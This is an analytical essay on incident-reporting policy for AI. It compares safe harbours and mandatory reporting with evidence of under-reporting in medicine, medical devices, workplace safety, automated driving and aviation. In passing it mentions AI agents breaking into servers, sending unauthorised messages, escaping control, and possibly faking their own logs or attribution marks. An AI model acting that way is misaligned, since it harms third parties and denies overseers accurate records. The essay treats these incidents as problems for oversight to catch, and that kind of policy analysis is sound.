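A *safe harbour* is a rule that limits penalties or liability for a firm that reports. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell (1994) showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* that this leniency need not make firms careless if the government reduces the penalty by the right amount.

Their reasoning starts from the fact that the government does not catch everyone who breaks a rule. Someone with a 20% chance of being caught and fined 50 expects to pay 10. If the government offers a certain penalty of just under 10 to anyone who confesses, confessing becomes the better choice. The expected penalty for breaking the rule barely changes, so people take about as much care as before. The government no longer has to look for those who confess, and they face a small, certain penalty instead of the risk of a larger one.

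The protected cost of 2.2 in the reporting example is this kind of discount. A firm that planned to conceal incidents already expected each one to cost 2.2 on average. If reporting costs the same, the firm has as much reason to prevent incidents as before, and the regulator learns about them.

The same reasoning limits how generous the discount should be, though the penalty that remains may look uncomfortably low. With a 5% chance of discovery, a firm would report an incident that would otherwise cost it 10 only if reporting cost it no more than 0.55. Many people would call that a licence to do harm. It would be better to make discovery more likely. If the chance rose to 50%, a firm would report even if reporting cost it 5.5, so the safe harbour could be much less lenient. Audits and tests by outsiders therefore reduce the leniency needed to get firms to report, as well as catching incidents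 themselves.

### The proposals from GovAI and the Frontier Model Forum

GovAI's September 2026 brief makes seven recommendations to American states and the EU. It does not present them as changes to a firm's incentives, but the model gives a way to compare them.

| GovAI's recommendation | Likely effect on the firm's choice |
|---|---|
| Extend mandatory reporting to near misses | Attaches a penalty to silence about events that have no victim to discover them |
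| Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use | Brings in events like the Hugging Face breach |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses | Raises the cost of reporting if a report is what sets off the investigation |
| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Raises the chance of discovery, because a victim can trace an agent to its operator |
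| Specify what data developers must preserve | Raises the chance of discovery, and makes it less useful not to look |
| Pilot safe harbours to encourage candid, early reports | Lowers the cost of reporting |
| Require plans to fix failures, with follow-up and shared lessons | Adds to the cost of reporting, but keeps protected firms from simply carrying on |

Some of these incentives work against one another. If a firm knows that a report will bring investigators into its offices, it has another reason to stay silent, which the safe harbour must outweigh. Legislators could avoid part of the problem by letting the regulator start an investigation however it learned of an incident, so that a firm could still be investigated if it stayed silent.

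Better attribution may be the most valuable item on the list, because it does not depend on the firm's honesty. If the Philadelphia police had been able to see that the murder tip came from an Anthropic test, they could have asked the company about it in July. In the example, raising the chance of discovery from 20% to 50% cuts the necessary fine from 40 to 10. But attribution requires agents to carry some reliable mark of who runs them, and an agent that fakes its own logs might also tamper with that mark.

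The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, set out the industry's position in an issue brief of 12 May 2026. It wants mandatory reporting to use specific definitions that are tied to concrete thresholds or categories of harm and written with the help of the firms that must report. It argues that overly broad definitions would produce so many reports that officials would miss the serious ones, and that vague definitions would lead each firm to report different things. It also says that deadlines should not assume a firm has already found the root cause, and warns that a duty to report does not give a government the ability to respond.

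The Forum thinks near misses generally belong in voluntary channels. It argues that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, legal liability or giving competitors an advantage, and that firms will share less if taking part in a sharing scheme can trigger a duty to report. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern, with limits on how recipients may use it. The Forum says the agreement's first year led to concrete safety improvements at member firms.

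This is partly right, since an official with six staff and ten thousand trivial reports is no better informed than one with no reports. But such a flood is unlikely under current American law. None of the best-known incidents of 2026 clearly met California's definition of a reportable incident, and a definition written with the help of the firms that must report would probably be no wider. The Forum published its brief two months before the Hugging Face breach, which may explain some of its confidence in voluntary channels.

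The Forum's agreement lets companies learn from one another's mistakes, but regulators are not party to it. The Forum says it is exploring how to share information with governments. Because officials cannot see what the firms exchange, they still need reports to estimate how often agents escape control.

GovAI and the Forum therefore disagree mainly about near misses, specifically whether a duty to report them would reduce the number that firms find and write down. Polinsky and Shavell's argument supports the Forum here, because a near miss has no victim and is therefore the kind of incident a firm can most easily avoid knowing about. I expect a duty backed only by a large fine would work badly. A duty to report near misses in aggregate, with no penalty for having had them and a real penalty for failing to monitor, would probably work somewhat better. No AI regulator has tried either one.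 Since the 1970s, aviation has offered protection to people who report their own mistakes, and they have sent in very large numbers of reports.

All of these proposals assume that some firm holds the records. Matias and Zhang object that this leaves out open models, which people download and run on their own machines. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that such models could power a worm that changes its strategy as it copies itself from device to device. The developer of an open model cannot see what happens on other people's machines, so no fine, however large, can make it report harm that occurs there.

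### The White House request to limit liability

On 12 November 2026, a month after telling AI companies that they must disclose incidents, the White House's Super Intelligence Force discussed how to encourage operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to disclose vulnerabilities and attacks without worrying about legal consequences (EconoTimes, *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears*, 2026, relaying Reuters). It adopted no rule.

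Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* says officials told agencies that their past standards for regulatory action might be outdated and might discourage sharing. It says the officials also urged agencies to set explicit limits on regulatory liability for 12 months, and possibly longer, for AI companies that voluntarily report critical incidents. Emergent is a software company and dates the meeting two days later than Reuters does, so its claim that the request covers AI developers needs better support.

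The written version appears to be a memo dated 7 December. It instructs agencies to review their policies on "cybersecurity vulnerabilities, incidents, and reporting" and to take lawful steps that encourage firms to share information (Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). It also directs agencies to propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting can bring (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*, citing Bloomberg). The memo covers incidents that firms have no legal duty to disclose. Firms must still fix the vulnerabilities they report.

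Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, described the memo as a message to the owners and operators of critical infrastructure "and other sectors", according to The News International's *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information* (2026). Although an AI developer may fall under "other sectors", the memo is about cybersecurity. A developer could probably use it if its agent hacked another company, but perhaps not if its agent sent visa applications through a public form or its chatbot encouraged self-harm.

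The November request is better seen as a complement to October's threats than as the reversal Emergent calls it. A firm weighs the consequences of reporting against those of silence, and a government can act on both. But neither measure is very definite. October's statement named no penalty, and the memo contains only a request that agencies look for protections, without granting any itself.

Federal agencies also control only part of the cost of reporting. If 4 of the 10 that a report costs in the example came from federal penalties and 6 from state lawsuits, foreign regulators and lost customers, complete federal immunity would still leave a cost of 6. Silence costs 2.2, so the firm would not report unless the fine for concealment rose to 20. A US agency's promise of immunity would not have protected OpenAI from the lawsuit in California or the inquiry in Brussels.

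Twelve months is short for a promise of this kind because the federal government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty. A firm that reports in November 2027 will therefore want a written commitment that outlasts the policy. Without one, its lawyers may reasonably advise it to delay reporting.

Congress can give firms firmer protection by statute. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from liability when they share technical information about cyber threats. According to its text on govinfo, the act also bars states from using that information to regulate a firm's lawful activity, except through rules on preventing cyber threats. It does not excuse unlawful conduct. But Stan writes that Congress let the protections lapse in January, and a law approved on 2 September extended the act only to 11 December 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups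 urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to run through 2035. The News International describes the December memo as a temporary fix in case Congress fails to renew the law.

### When a safe harbour becomes immunity

Stan's article describes the protection in two ways. In one, the government promises not to use information against a firm that volunteered it in good faith. In the other, a firm that comes forward could avoid legal liability for the incident itself. The second protection is much broader. Under the first, a prosecutor who learns the same facts from the victim's server can still use them, but under the second, the firm could avoid liability by sending an email.

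In the reporting example, a safe harbour that cuts the cost of an incident to zero leads the firm to report every incident. It also lowers the expected cost of causing an incident from 2.2 to zero, so the firm has no financial reason to prevent the next one. An official who judged the policy by the number of reports would call it a success even as incidents rose.

Privacy and consumer groups are already wary of such arrangements. In *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, the executive director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) criticises a Senate telecommunications security bill that would limit technology firms' liability and states' power to enforce the law. He calls the bill dangerous at a time when AI is uncovering software vulnerabilities at an alarming pace. The bill is not about AI incident reports, and protection that a firm earns by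 reporting is easier to defend than a general limit on liability. But his objection to limiting state enforcement would apply to any federal safe harbour that overrode state law, which is also the kind most likely to persuade a firm to report.

A regulator can limit this protection and still keep most of its benefit. It can waive or reduce its own fines but leave victims free to claim compensation, as the EU AI Act does for firms in regulatory sandboxes. It can refuse protection for deliberate or reckless conduct, and for incidents that a firm reports only after a journalist has asked about them. It can also protect a firm only for the facts it disclosed. A vague report would then give little protection, so the firm's lawyers would have a reason to include more detail.

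On those terms, Anthropic could have claimed a reduced fine for the break-ins it found in its own logs, had any fine applied, but the three organisations could still have sued. OpenAI would have received little credit for admitting to the Hugging Face breach, because the victim had already made it public. It might have received much more in late May if someone had reported the unauthorised messages its own team had seen.

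## How much is missing where reporting is compulsory

Safe harbours give firms a reason to report, but many dangerous industries also have laws that require it. Some of these laws are more than fifty years old, so researchers have had time to compare the incidents reported to the government with those that occurred. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine such industries in the United States for lessons about AI. The table summarises the reporting requirements in each.

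| Sector | Who must report | What people may report voluntarily | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Plant operators | The public's safety concerns, through a hotline | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| Aviation | Airlines, for accidents and certain collisions | Employees' accounts of hazards and mistakes | Federal Aviation Administration; an independent accident board |
| Pesticides | Manufacturers | Complaints from the public | Federal and state environmental agencies |
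| Medicines and medical devices | Manufacturers; hospitals, for some device events | Reports from doctors and patients | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| Cybersecurity | Companies covered by breach notification laws | Threat information, shared within industry groups | State attorneys general, for breaches |
| Dams | No compulsory system in the review | Incidents, sent to independent databases | The databases' own staff |
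| Rail | Railway companies, for accidents | Employees' accounts of close calls | Federal Railroad Administration |
| Workplace safety | Most employers with more than ten staff, outside low-risk industries | Near misses, usually inside the firm | Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) |
| Healthcare | Hospitals, for severe incidents | Staff reports of errors and near misses | State agencies |

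Compulsory reporting mostly covers the worst outcomes, such as deaths and serious injuries, and the government learns of milder events only if somebody reports them voluntarily. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) blame healthcare's reliance on voluntary reports for unreported incidents and data that can't be compared. They recommend combining compulsory, voluntary and public reporting.

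A reporting duty also captures only the incidents its wording covers. Wei and Heim cite research by Kesari on state data breach laws, some of which exempted breaches of encrypted data. Companies in those states did not report thefts in which the thieves also took the encryption key. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed the loophole.

### Medicines

Doctors and drug companies report under different rules, but people often quote figures about one as if they described the other. In the United States, Britain and many other countries, doctors may report suspected drug reactions to the regulator but do not have to, while the company that sells the drug must report the serious reactions it learns about.

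*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had measured how many reactions go unreported. In each study, researchers looked intensively for reactions among patients in hospitals or general practices and then checked how many had also reached a local, regional or national reporting system. The median under-reporting rate was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. This spread greatly affects any estimate of cases from reports. Sixty reports would represent 1,000 reactions if 94% went unreported, but about 330 at 82% and 3,000 at 98%.

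Doctors report serious reactions more often, though not by much. In general practice, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 95% overall and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospitals it was 95% even for serious reactions. Nineteen studies each looked for one serious reaction to one drug, and their median was 85%.

Even an unmistakable drug reaction can go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis, which is often fatal, makes the skin blister and come away over much of the body. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study that found 674 episodes over six years, of which the national monitoring programme had received reports of 4%, or about 27. The same review cites an Australian hospital where staff had reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions to drugs. Reporting may therefore depend as much on a hospital's habits as on the severity of the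 harm.

The 94% figure probably overstates the loss of reports that regulators want. Some of the studies counted every reaction, including mild and familiar ones, whereas Britain's regulator, for example, asks doctors to report only serious reactions to established medicines. The figure is also a median of very different studies, so it is not a reliable estimate for any particular drug.

Doctors seldom have anything to gain from hiding a drug reaction, but they may not connect a rash with a drug, or may assume that the regulator already knows. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) updated a 2009 review that had found a strong link between under-reporting and what health professionals know and think about reporting.

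Drug companies must report to the FDA within 15 days any reaction that is both serious and absent from the drug's label. *Drug manufacturers' delayed disclosure of serious and unexpected adverse events* (Ma, Marinovic and Karaca-Mandic, 2015) examined 1.6 million of these reports from 2004 to June 2014. According to MDedge's *Drug manufacturers delayed reporting serious unexpected adverse events*, 9.94% arrived late, including reports of more than 40,000 deaths. About 12% of the reports involving a death were late, compared with 10% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the patient's age, sex, weight and other prescriptions, and for who had told the company about the reaction.

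Ma and colleagues thought that companies might spend longer verifying a death, though the rules allow no extra time for this. They also suspected that their figure was too low. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Drug manufacturers delay reporting serious adverse events* reports their reason, which was that the FDA had sent warning letters accusing manufacturers of classifying serious events as less serious, so that the 15-day rule no longer applied. The editor of the journal that published the study said that companies had faced no disciplinary action for missing the deadline.

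The companies' 10% and the doctors' 94% cannot be compared directly because they apply to different steps. Ma and colleagues could measure lateness only in reports that arrived. Suppose that 1,000 patients have serious reactions, doctors report 60 of them, all to the companies, and the companies send 90% of those reports to the FDA on time. The agency would have 54 reports by the deadline. If the companies sent every report on time, it would have 60. If doctors reported twice as often and the companies were as slow as before, it would have 108.

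### Medical devices

Manufacturers submit more than 95% of the reports in the FDA's public database on medical devices, according to *Nearly one-third of device adverse event reports were late or missing data* (Schneider, 2025). They have 30 days to report after learning that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could cause one. The European Union allows two days for a serious threat to public health, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious incidents, according to *Global pharmacovigilance reporting*. The EU AI Act sets the same three limits for high-risk AI.

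Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers*, measured how well manufacturers meet the American reporting deadline. For reports the FDA received from September 2019 to December 2022, they compared when the manufacturer said it had learned of the event with when the report arrived.

| Type of event | Reports | More than 30 days after notice | Share |
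|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7.4% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 12.8% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14.0% |
| All | 4,432,548 | 600,497 | 13.5% |

BMJ Group's press release for the study, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, gives a headline figure of over 1.2 million late reports. More than half of those, 685,094, have missing or invalid dates, so nobody can tell whether they were late. It is safer to say that 71% of reports were demonstrably on time, 14% were late and 15% could not be checked.

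Two thirds of the late reports arrived more than 180 days after notice, so careful verification does not explain most of the lateness. A company that needed a little longer to confirm the facts would miss the deadline by days or weeks. More than half of the late reports came from three of the 3,028 manufacturers and involved only 13 devices. Among reports with usable dates, 22.4% were late for the riskiest class of device and 6.9% for the least risky.

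The study also relied on manufacturers to say when they learned of a fault, so a company that had known for a year but reported learning of it last week would count as on time. California's 15-day deadline for reporting AI incidents has the same weakness, because it runs from discovery and the developer's own records establish that date.

Many events never reach a manufacturer. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health workers and found that about 45% had come across a harmful event involving a device, but only 17% had ever reported one. The gap between events and reports is probably wider than these figures suggest, because a nurse who saw ten events and reported one counts as having reported.

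The FDA created another gap. From 1997, it let some manufacturers replace individual reports of well-known problems with quarterly summaries, which did not appear in the public database. Reporters drew attention to the scheme two decades later in KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm*, which found that at least 1.1 million incidents had gone into the internal files since 2016. Shuren, who then ran the agency's device centre, ended the scheme in 2019. In *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, he counted 108 exemptions and said that the summaries had freed staff to look for new and less understood risks.

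The FDA then released the files, and KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* counted 5.7 million incidents. The clearest case is the surgical stapler, which cuts and seals tissue during operations. The public database held 84 reports of harm from staplers when the FDA acknowledged nearly 10,000 in its summary reports, so a surgeon searching it would have found fewer than one in a hundred. Yet when one surgeon surveyed leading colleagues, more than two thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew somebody who had.

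The summaries also contained 176 deaths, although the scheme accepted reports of deaths only in certain heart valve cases. KFF Health News found that 59 of them were ineligible and that manufacturers appeared to have corrected only eight. The FDA replied that ineligible deaths made up 0.001% of all the reports in the scheme. That is correct, but the total includes a large number of reports about faulty glucose meters and dental implants.

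In this case the regulator had information that doctors, patients and researchers lacked. The scheme's successor puts its summaries in the public database and excludes deaths and serious injuries from them. However, 87% of device types are eligible, and one entry can represent 156 events, so a researcher who counts entries will get the wrong total. For the same reason, periodic summaries of AI near misses, which Arnold and Llerena favour as a lighter burden on firms, would need to state how many events each one covers.

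### Workplace injuries

American employers with more than ten staff must log every work-related injury that needs more than first aid, unless they are in an industry with a low injury rate. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys employers each year and uses their logs to produce national figures. The US Government Accountability Office reported in *Workplace Safety and Health* (2009) that about 1.5 million of 8.6 million private worksites had to keep a log. Those worksites employed 53 million of the 112.5 million workers whom OSHA protects.

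Kenneth Rosenman of Michigan State University and colleagues estimated how much the survey misses in *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?* (2006). They matched the cases that Michigan employers had reported to the bureau for 1999 to 2001 with four other sources, including workers' compensation claims and doctors' reports of occupational disease. The survey had missed 61% of the injuries and illnesses that appeared in at least one source, and an estimated 68% when cases missing from all the sources were included.

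Some of that gap may come from errors in matching survey records to compensation claims. If the two records spell a worker's name differently, one injury looks like two, and the survey seems to have missed one. Some compensation claims are also for injuries that employers do not have to log. But these problems would have to be very common to account for most of a 61% gap.

GAO looked for the reasons by surveying a random sample of occupational doctors, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. More than a third said that workers or employers had pressed them to give insufficient medical treatment so that an injury would not have to go in the log. The recording rule creates an incentive to do this. Employers must record a cut closed with stitches, but not one closed with adhesive strips, which count as first aid. An employer who presses a nurse to use strips can therefore leave the injury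 out while keeping the log accurate under the rule.

Workers also have reasons to keep quiet. Center for Effective Government's *OSHA Misses Injuries and Illnesses, GAO Says* reports that 67% of the practitioners had seen workers who feared discipline for reporting an injury. Some firms give prizes for low injury rates, so a worker who reports a sprain can cost colleagues their bonus. Employers may under-report to hold down compensation costs or to win contracts from customers that look at injury rates. GAO also found that some of the people who keep the logs misunderstood the recording rules.

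OSHA did little to find the missing cases. Each year it audited about 250 of the roughly 130,000 worksites it surveyed in dangerous industries. It did not always require inspectors to interview workers, the only people who could contradict the employer's records. Inspectors also usually arrived about two years after the injuries, when many of the workers had left. GAO recommended interviews and quicker audits, and OSHA agreed.

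Many employers also fail to file required injury reports. GAO later estimated that 35% of the establishments required to submit an annual injury summary to OSHA did so for 2016, 42% for 2017 and 46% for 2018, when about 247,000 sent nothing. Employers must file even if they had no injuries. This nil-return rule let GAO estimate how many establishments had failed to report, but it did not ensure that they filed.

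Recorded injury rates fell fairly steadily from 1992 to 2007, and Labor Department officials often cited the fall as proof that their programmes worked. Part of the fall was surely real, because the country had lost almost a quarter of its manufacturing jobs since 1998 and rates fell in other countries too. But published rates would also have fallen if employers had become better at keeping injuries out of the logs.

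### Automated driving

Crashes of automated cars are the closest precedent for AI incidents. A few technology firms build the systems, the vehicles record what they do, and the firms see the recordings before any official does.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, had already seen how carmakers use vague rules. Wei and Heim recount that when NHTSA asked manufacturers for documents on safety defects, some denied that a defect existed, gave confusing answers or said the problem had nothing to do with safety. One of these manufacturers later recalled the cars for the fault NHTSA had identified.

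NHTSA's Standing General Order of June 2021 requires firms to report crashes based on physical events, whether or not they think their product has a defect. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under at least some conditions, and driver-assistance systems, which steer and control speed while a person supervises. A firm must report a crash on a public road if the system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand and the crash had one of the listed results, such as a death, an injury treated in hospital or an inflated airbag. The 30-second window prevents a firm from leaving out a crash because its software handed control to the driver just before the impact. Firms originally had one day to report the serious crashes.

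An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 gave firms five days to report and narrowed what they must report. A tow alone no longer makes a driver-assistance crash reportable. For automated driving systems, firms may leave out minor crashes with property damage of $1,000 or less. NHTSA presented this as a way to remove unnecessary paperwork. The change may do little harm to safety, but it does weaken the statistics, because reports of driver-assistance crashes could fall after June 2025 without any car having become safer. Comparisons of the years before and after the change have to exclude tow-only crashes from the earlier data.

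The order covers only crashes that a firm knows about. In June 2022, NHTSA published about the first ten months of data on driver assistance, and Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 crashes. Tesla's cars send data to the company automatically, whereas many carmakers learn of a crash only when a customer complains or a lawyer writes. NHTSA warned readers about this difference, and that crash rates cannot be calculated from the figures because the order does not collect miles driven. Firms that log their products well therefore look worse in the data, as they do in AI.

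On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA on time, but its written reports left out the dragging, the part its own software was to blame for.

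Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise to investigate, found that by the time the company met officials the day after the crash, more than 100 employees knew its car had dragged a pedestrian. The firm blamed poor judgement, weak leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators. It said Cruise tried to play officials the full video over a bad internet connection, and that nobody from the company then pointed out what it showed. California's motor vehicle department said it learned of the dragging from another government agency.

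The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits that October. Cruise later settled with California's utilities commission for $112,500, and in September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. In November 2024, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and it paid a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. The fines totaled about $2.1 million, but losing the permits was a far heavier penalty for a company whose business was driverless taxis.

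A regulator who measured compliance by counting crashes would have found nothing wrong, because the crash was in the database and had been reported on time. Studies like those of Hazell and Shakir or Rosenman could not detect the problem either, because they measure whether an event appears in the records, not whether the account of it is true.

In August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry after finding that Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. Most of the reports had been due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla attributed the delay to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA set out to establish the cause and extent of the delays, whether any crashes were still unreported, and whether the reports included all the required data.

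If Tesla's explanation is right, a fault in one firm's software distorted the national crash figures for months, and nobody outside Tesla could see the missing crashes until it reported them. A batch of old crashes also makes the month they arrive look more dangerous than it was. NHTSA could detect the delay once the late reports arrived, because each report gives the dates of both the crash and the submission.

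### Ignorance, thresholds, delay and concealment

These cases are easier to use if the causes are kept apart, because each one leaves different traces and needs a different remedy.

| Cause | Where it did most damage | How somebody found it | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance: nobody noticed the harm, linked it to the product or knew the rule | Doctors' reports of drug reactions; part of the injury gap | Researchers searched for cases independently | A duty to search, training, simpler rules |
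| Thresholds: the rule did not ask for the event, or let it go elsewhere | Device summaries; towed cars; worksites exempt from logs | Reporters and auditors read the exemptions | A change in the rule |
| Delay: the report came, but late | Drug companies, device makers, Tesla | Officials or researchers compared two dates | Routine checks of dates, with penalties |
| Concealment: somebody knew and withheld or altered the facts | Cruise; pressure on occupational nurses and doctors | Video, other agencies, confidential surveys | Evidence from outside the firm, with serious penalties |

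Ignorance seems to account for the largest measured losses, and delay for much smaller ones. This ranking is uncertain because delay is the easiest to measure. Anyone with the database can calculate it from the recorded dates, whereas a concealed event enters the statistics only after somebody uncovers it. Concealment may be rarer than ignorance, as the medical evidence suggests, or just harder to detect.

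The causes also overlap. If a nurse closes a deep cut with adhesive strips because the manager is watching, the injury stays below the threshold and the log contains no false statement. A drug company that classifies a serious reaction as minor may have made an honest mistake. California's definition of a critical safety incident leaves AI developers a similar choice about which events count.

### How far the figures carry over to AI

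Simple failure to file, which GAO found at half the establishments it counted, ought to be rare among frontier AI developers. Only a few firms train the most capable models, so a regulator can telephone them every month, whereas 1.5 million American employers had to keep injury logs. But firms in a small industry can still report late or incompletely, and one firm's lapse can then distort the whole national picture. Three companies produced more than half of the late device reports, and in the small automated driving industry, Cruise and Tesla both failed to give NHTSA a full and prompt account.

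However, the number is small only for developers. Banks, hospitals, schools and shops that use AI are as numerous as employers, and their staff are in much the same position as doctors. They may see harm without recognising that a model contributed to it, and they have little reason to take the time to report it.

Some harms from AI are also harder to recognise than others. When an agent breaks into another company's server, someone who reads the logs can usually tell what happened, so these incidents resemble crashes. A chatbot's part in a suicide is more like a drug reaction, because the person may have been ill already and nobody can observe what would have happened without the chatbot. The high rates of under-reporting in medicine are a better guide to this second kind of harm than to the first.

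The FDA's device database gives some direct evidence, because it already covers medical products that use AI. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 823 of these products and the 943 reports linked to them between 2010 and 2023. Fewer than five products accounted for more than 98% of the reports, leaving fewer than 20 reports for the other 800 or so. Among devices without AI, the equivalent share was about 85%. Either nearly all AI devices are very safe or their failures are going unreported. The database can't show which, because it doesn't record how much each device was used. The paper adds that the few companies with many reports may simply be the most diligent about reporting.

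The reports that did arrive often lacked basic details. None gave the location of the event, and 32% had no date, against 22% for devices in general. Both reported deaths appear to have been unrelated to the device. The form's only categories are malfunction, injury and death, and none of them fits a model that works well on the patients it was trained on but badly on others. A doctor who misses a tumour because the software missed it will probably not think the software has malfunctioned.

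The developer's best argument is its record-keeping. No doctor stores every conversation with every patient, but an AI firm can store nearly everything its models do and search those records years later. This should make a high reporting rate achievable, at least for incidents on the firm's own servers, and it lets an auditor check the firm's reports. But good records only make incidents easier to find. They don't ensure that the firm looks for them or reports them. Cruise had video of the dragging, Tesla's cars transmit their own crash data, and Anthropic held the transcripts of its models' break-ins for months before reading them.

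Users also complain mostly to firms rather than to the state. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll of consumers who had reported problems with products: 81% had told the shop or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a government agency. Most developers of AI models also run the service people use, so they receive nearly all user complaints. A regulator could learn a lot by requiring them to count the complaints that allege harm.

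None of the percentages in this section can be applied directly to AI. For harm to users' health, assuming that one case in five gets reported would be optimistic by the standards of the medical evidence. For agents that escape control, the driving cases suggest checking whether each report is complete and correctly dated, as well as asking how many incidents went unreported.

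## What protected voluntary reporting achieves

Doctors gain nothing by reporting a drug reaction, and most reactions go unreported. American pilots who report their own mistakes can avoid a fine or a suspended licence, and in 2023 they and other aviation workers filed 106,087 reports with a voluntary scheme. That scheme protects individual employees, but the rules on AI incidents apply to companies. Evidence about companies comes mainly from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which reduces penalties for firms that report their own violations. In 1991 it also offered chemical makers an amnesty for safety studies they should already have handed over.

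### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake that autumn. They told their company, but according to NASA (2021), there was no mechanism for sharing the warning with other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975 and soon handed the reports to NASA, the space agency. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA recognised that people in aviation would be reluctant to trust a scheme run by the agency that could punish them. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* and FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describe how the system works:

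1. A pilot, controller, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else describes an unsafe event or a hazard, online or on a postage-paid form. A strip at the top of the form holds the reporter's name and contact details.
2. Two analysts with long experience in aviation screen the report within five working days.
3. If the report describes a crime or an accident, NASA passes it to the authorities with the name still attached.
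4. If it describes a hazard that somebody ought to fix, NASA removes the identifying details and sends an alert to an organisation with the power to act.
5. Analysts combine reports about the same event and choose some for detailed study. They may telephone the reporter with questions.
6. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to the reporter without keeping a copy. It deletes the names of people and, according to NASA (2021), of companies. It then destroys the original and puts the coded account in a public database.

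NASA probably doesn't fully process most of the reports it receives. In an older article, InvestigateWest wrote that NASA fully processed 20% of them and quoted the reporting system's director as saying that its funding had been flat since 1997.

The returned strip is the reporter's proof of filing. Suppose a pilot climbs 400 feet above the assigned altitude, a controller notices, and the FAA opens a case. If the pilot filed a report within 10 days, the FAA can still find a violation but will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence. This waiver applies only if the mistake was inadvertent and the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. It excludes crimes, accidents and events that show the pilot to be unqualified.

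The FAA may not ask NASA for a pilot's report or use it in an enforcement case, though it can act on the same facts if it learns them elsewhere. A pilot who is unsure whether anyone noticed a mistake therefore has good reason to file, because filing adds almost nothing to the risk of punishment and removes most of the penalty if someone did notice.

From 2014 to 2023, NASA received about 928,000 reports and issued 1,556 alerts, or roughly one for every 600 reports. A quarter of the alerts concerned the condition of airport facilities. After one of them, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that crews could misread in bad weather. After another, an FAA office found that two charts gave different directions for the same holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait. NASA cannot order repairs, and its evidence of benefit consists of repairs like these, not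 a measured fall in accidents. Its monthly newsletter of lessons from the reports had more than 33,200 email subscribers in 2023.

### What the volume of reports can't show

NASA warns that the number of reports on a subject in its data cannot show how common the problem is, because reporters choose whether to write in and nobody verifies what they write. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, a reference article, says people often ignore this and recommends caution with any statistic based only on the number of reports.

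The number of reports the system receives can change without a matching change in safety. In November 2009, NASA began to receive copies of reports that air traffic controllers had filed under a new scheme of their own. Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* records that controllers' reports rose from about 1% of NASA's previous annual intake to about 10%. Someone who did not know about the new scheme could have mistaken this for a tenfold deterioration in air traffic control. Total intake also fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet, but this did not mean that flying had become 39% safer.

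AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reported that NASA called the 2023 surge in reports a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture". People who trust a scheme use it more, so NASA may be right, but a rise in dangerous events would also produce more reports.

Voluntary schemes can nevertheless capture most incidents under the right conditions. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. A bird strike often leaves a mark on the aircraft, several people may see it, and nobody is to blame. At least ten other systems supplement the main one, and air traffic staff contribute 7% of the reports. Few AI incidents meet all of these conditions, since usually only the firm responsible can read the logs.

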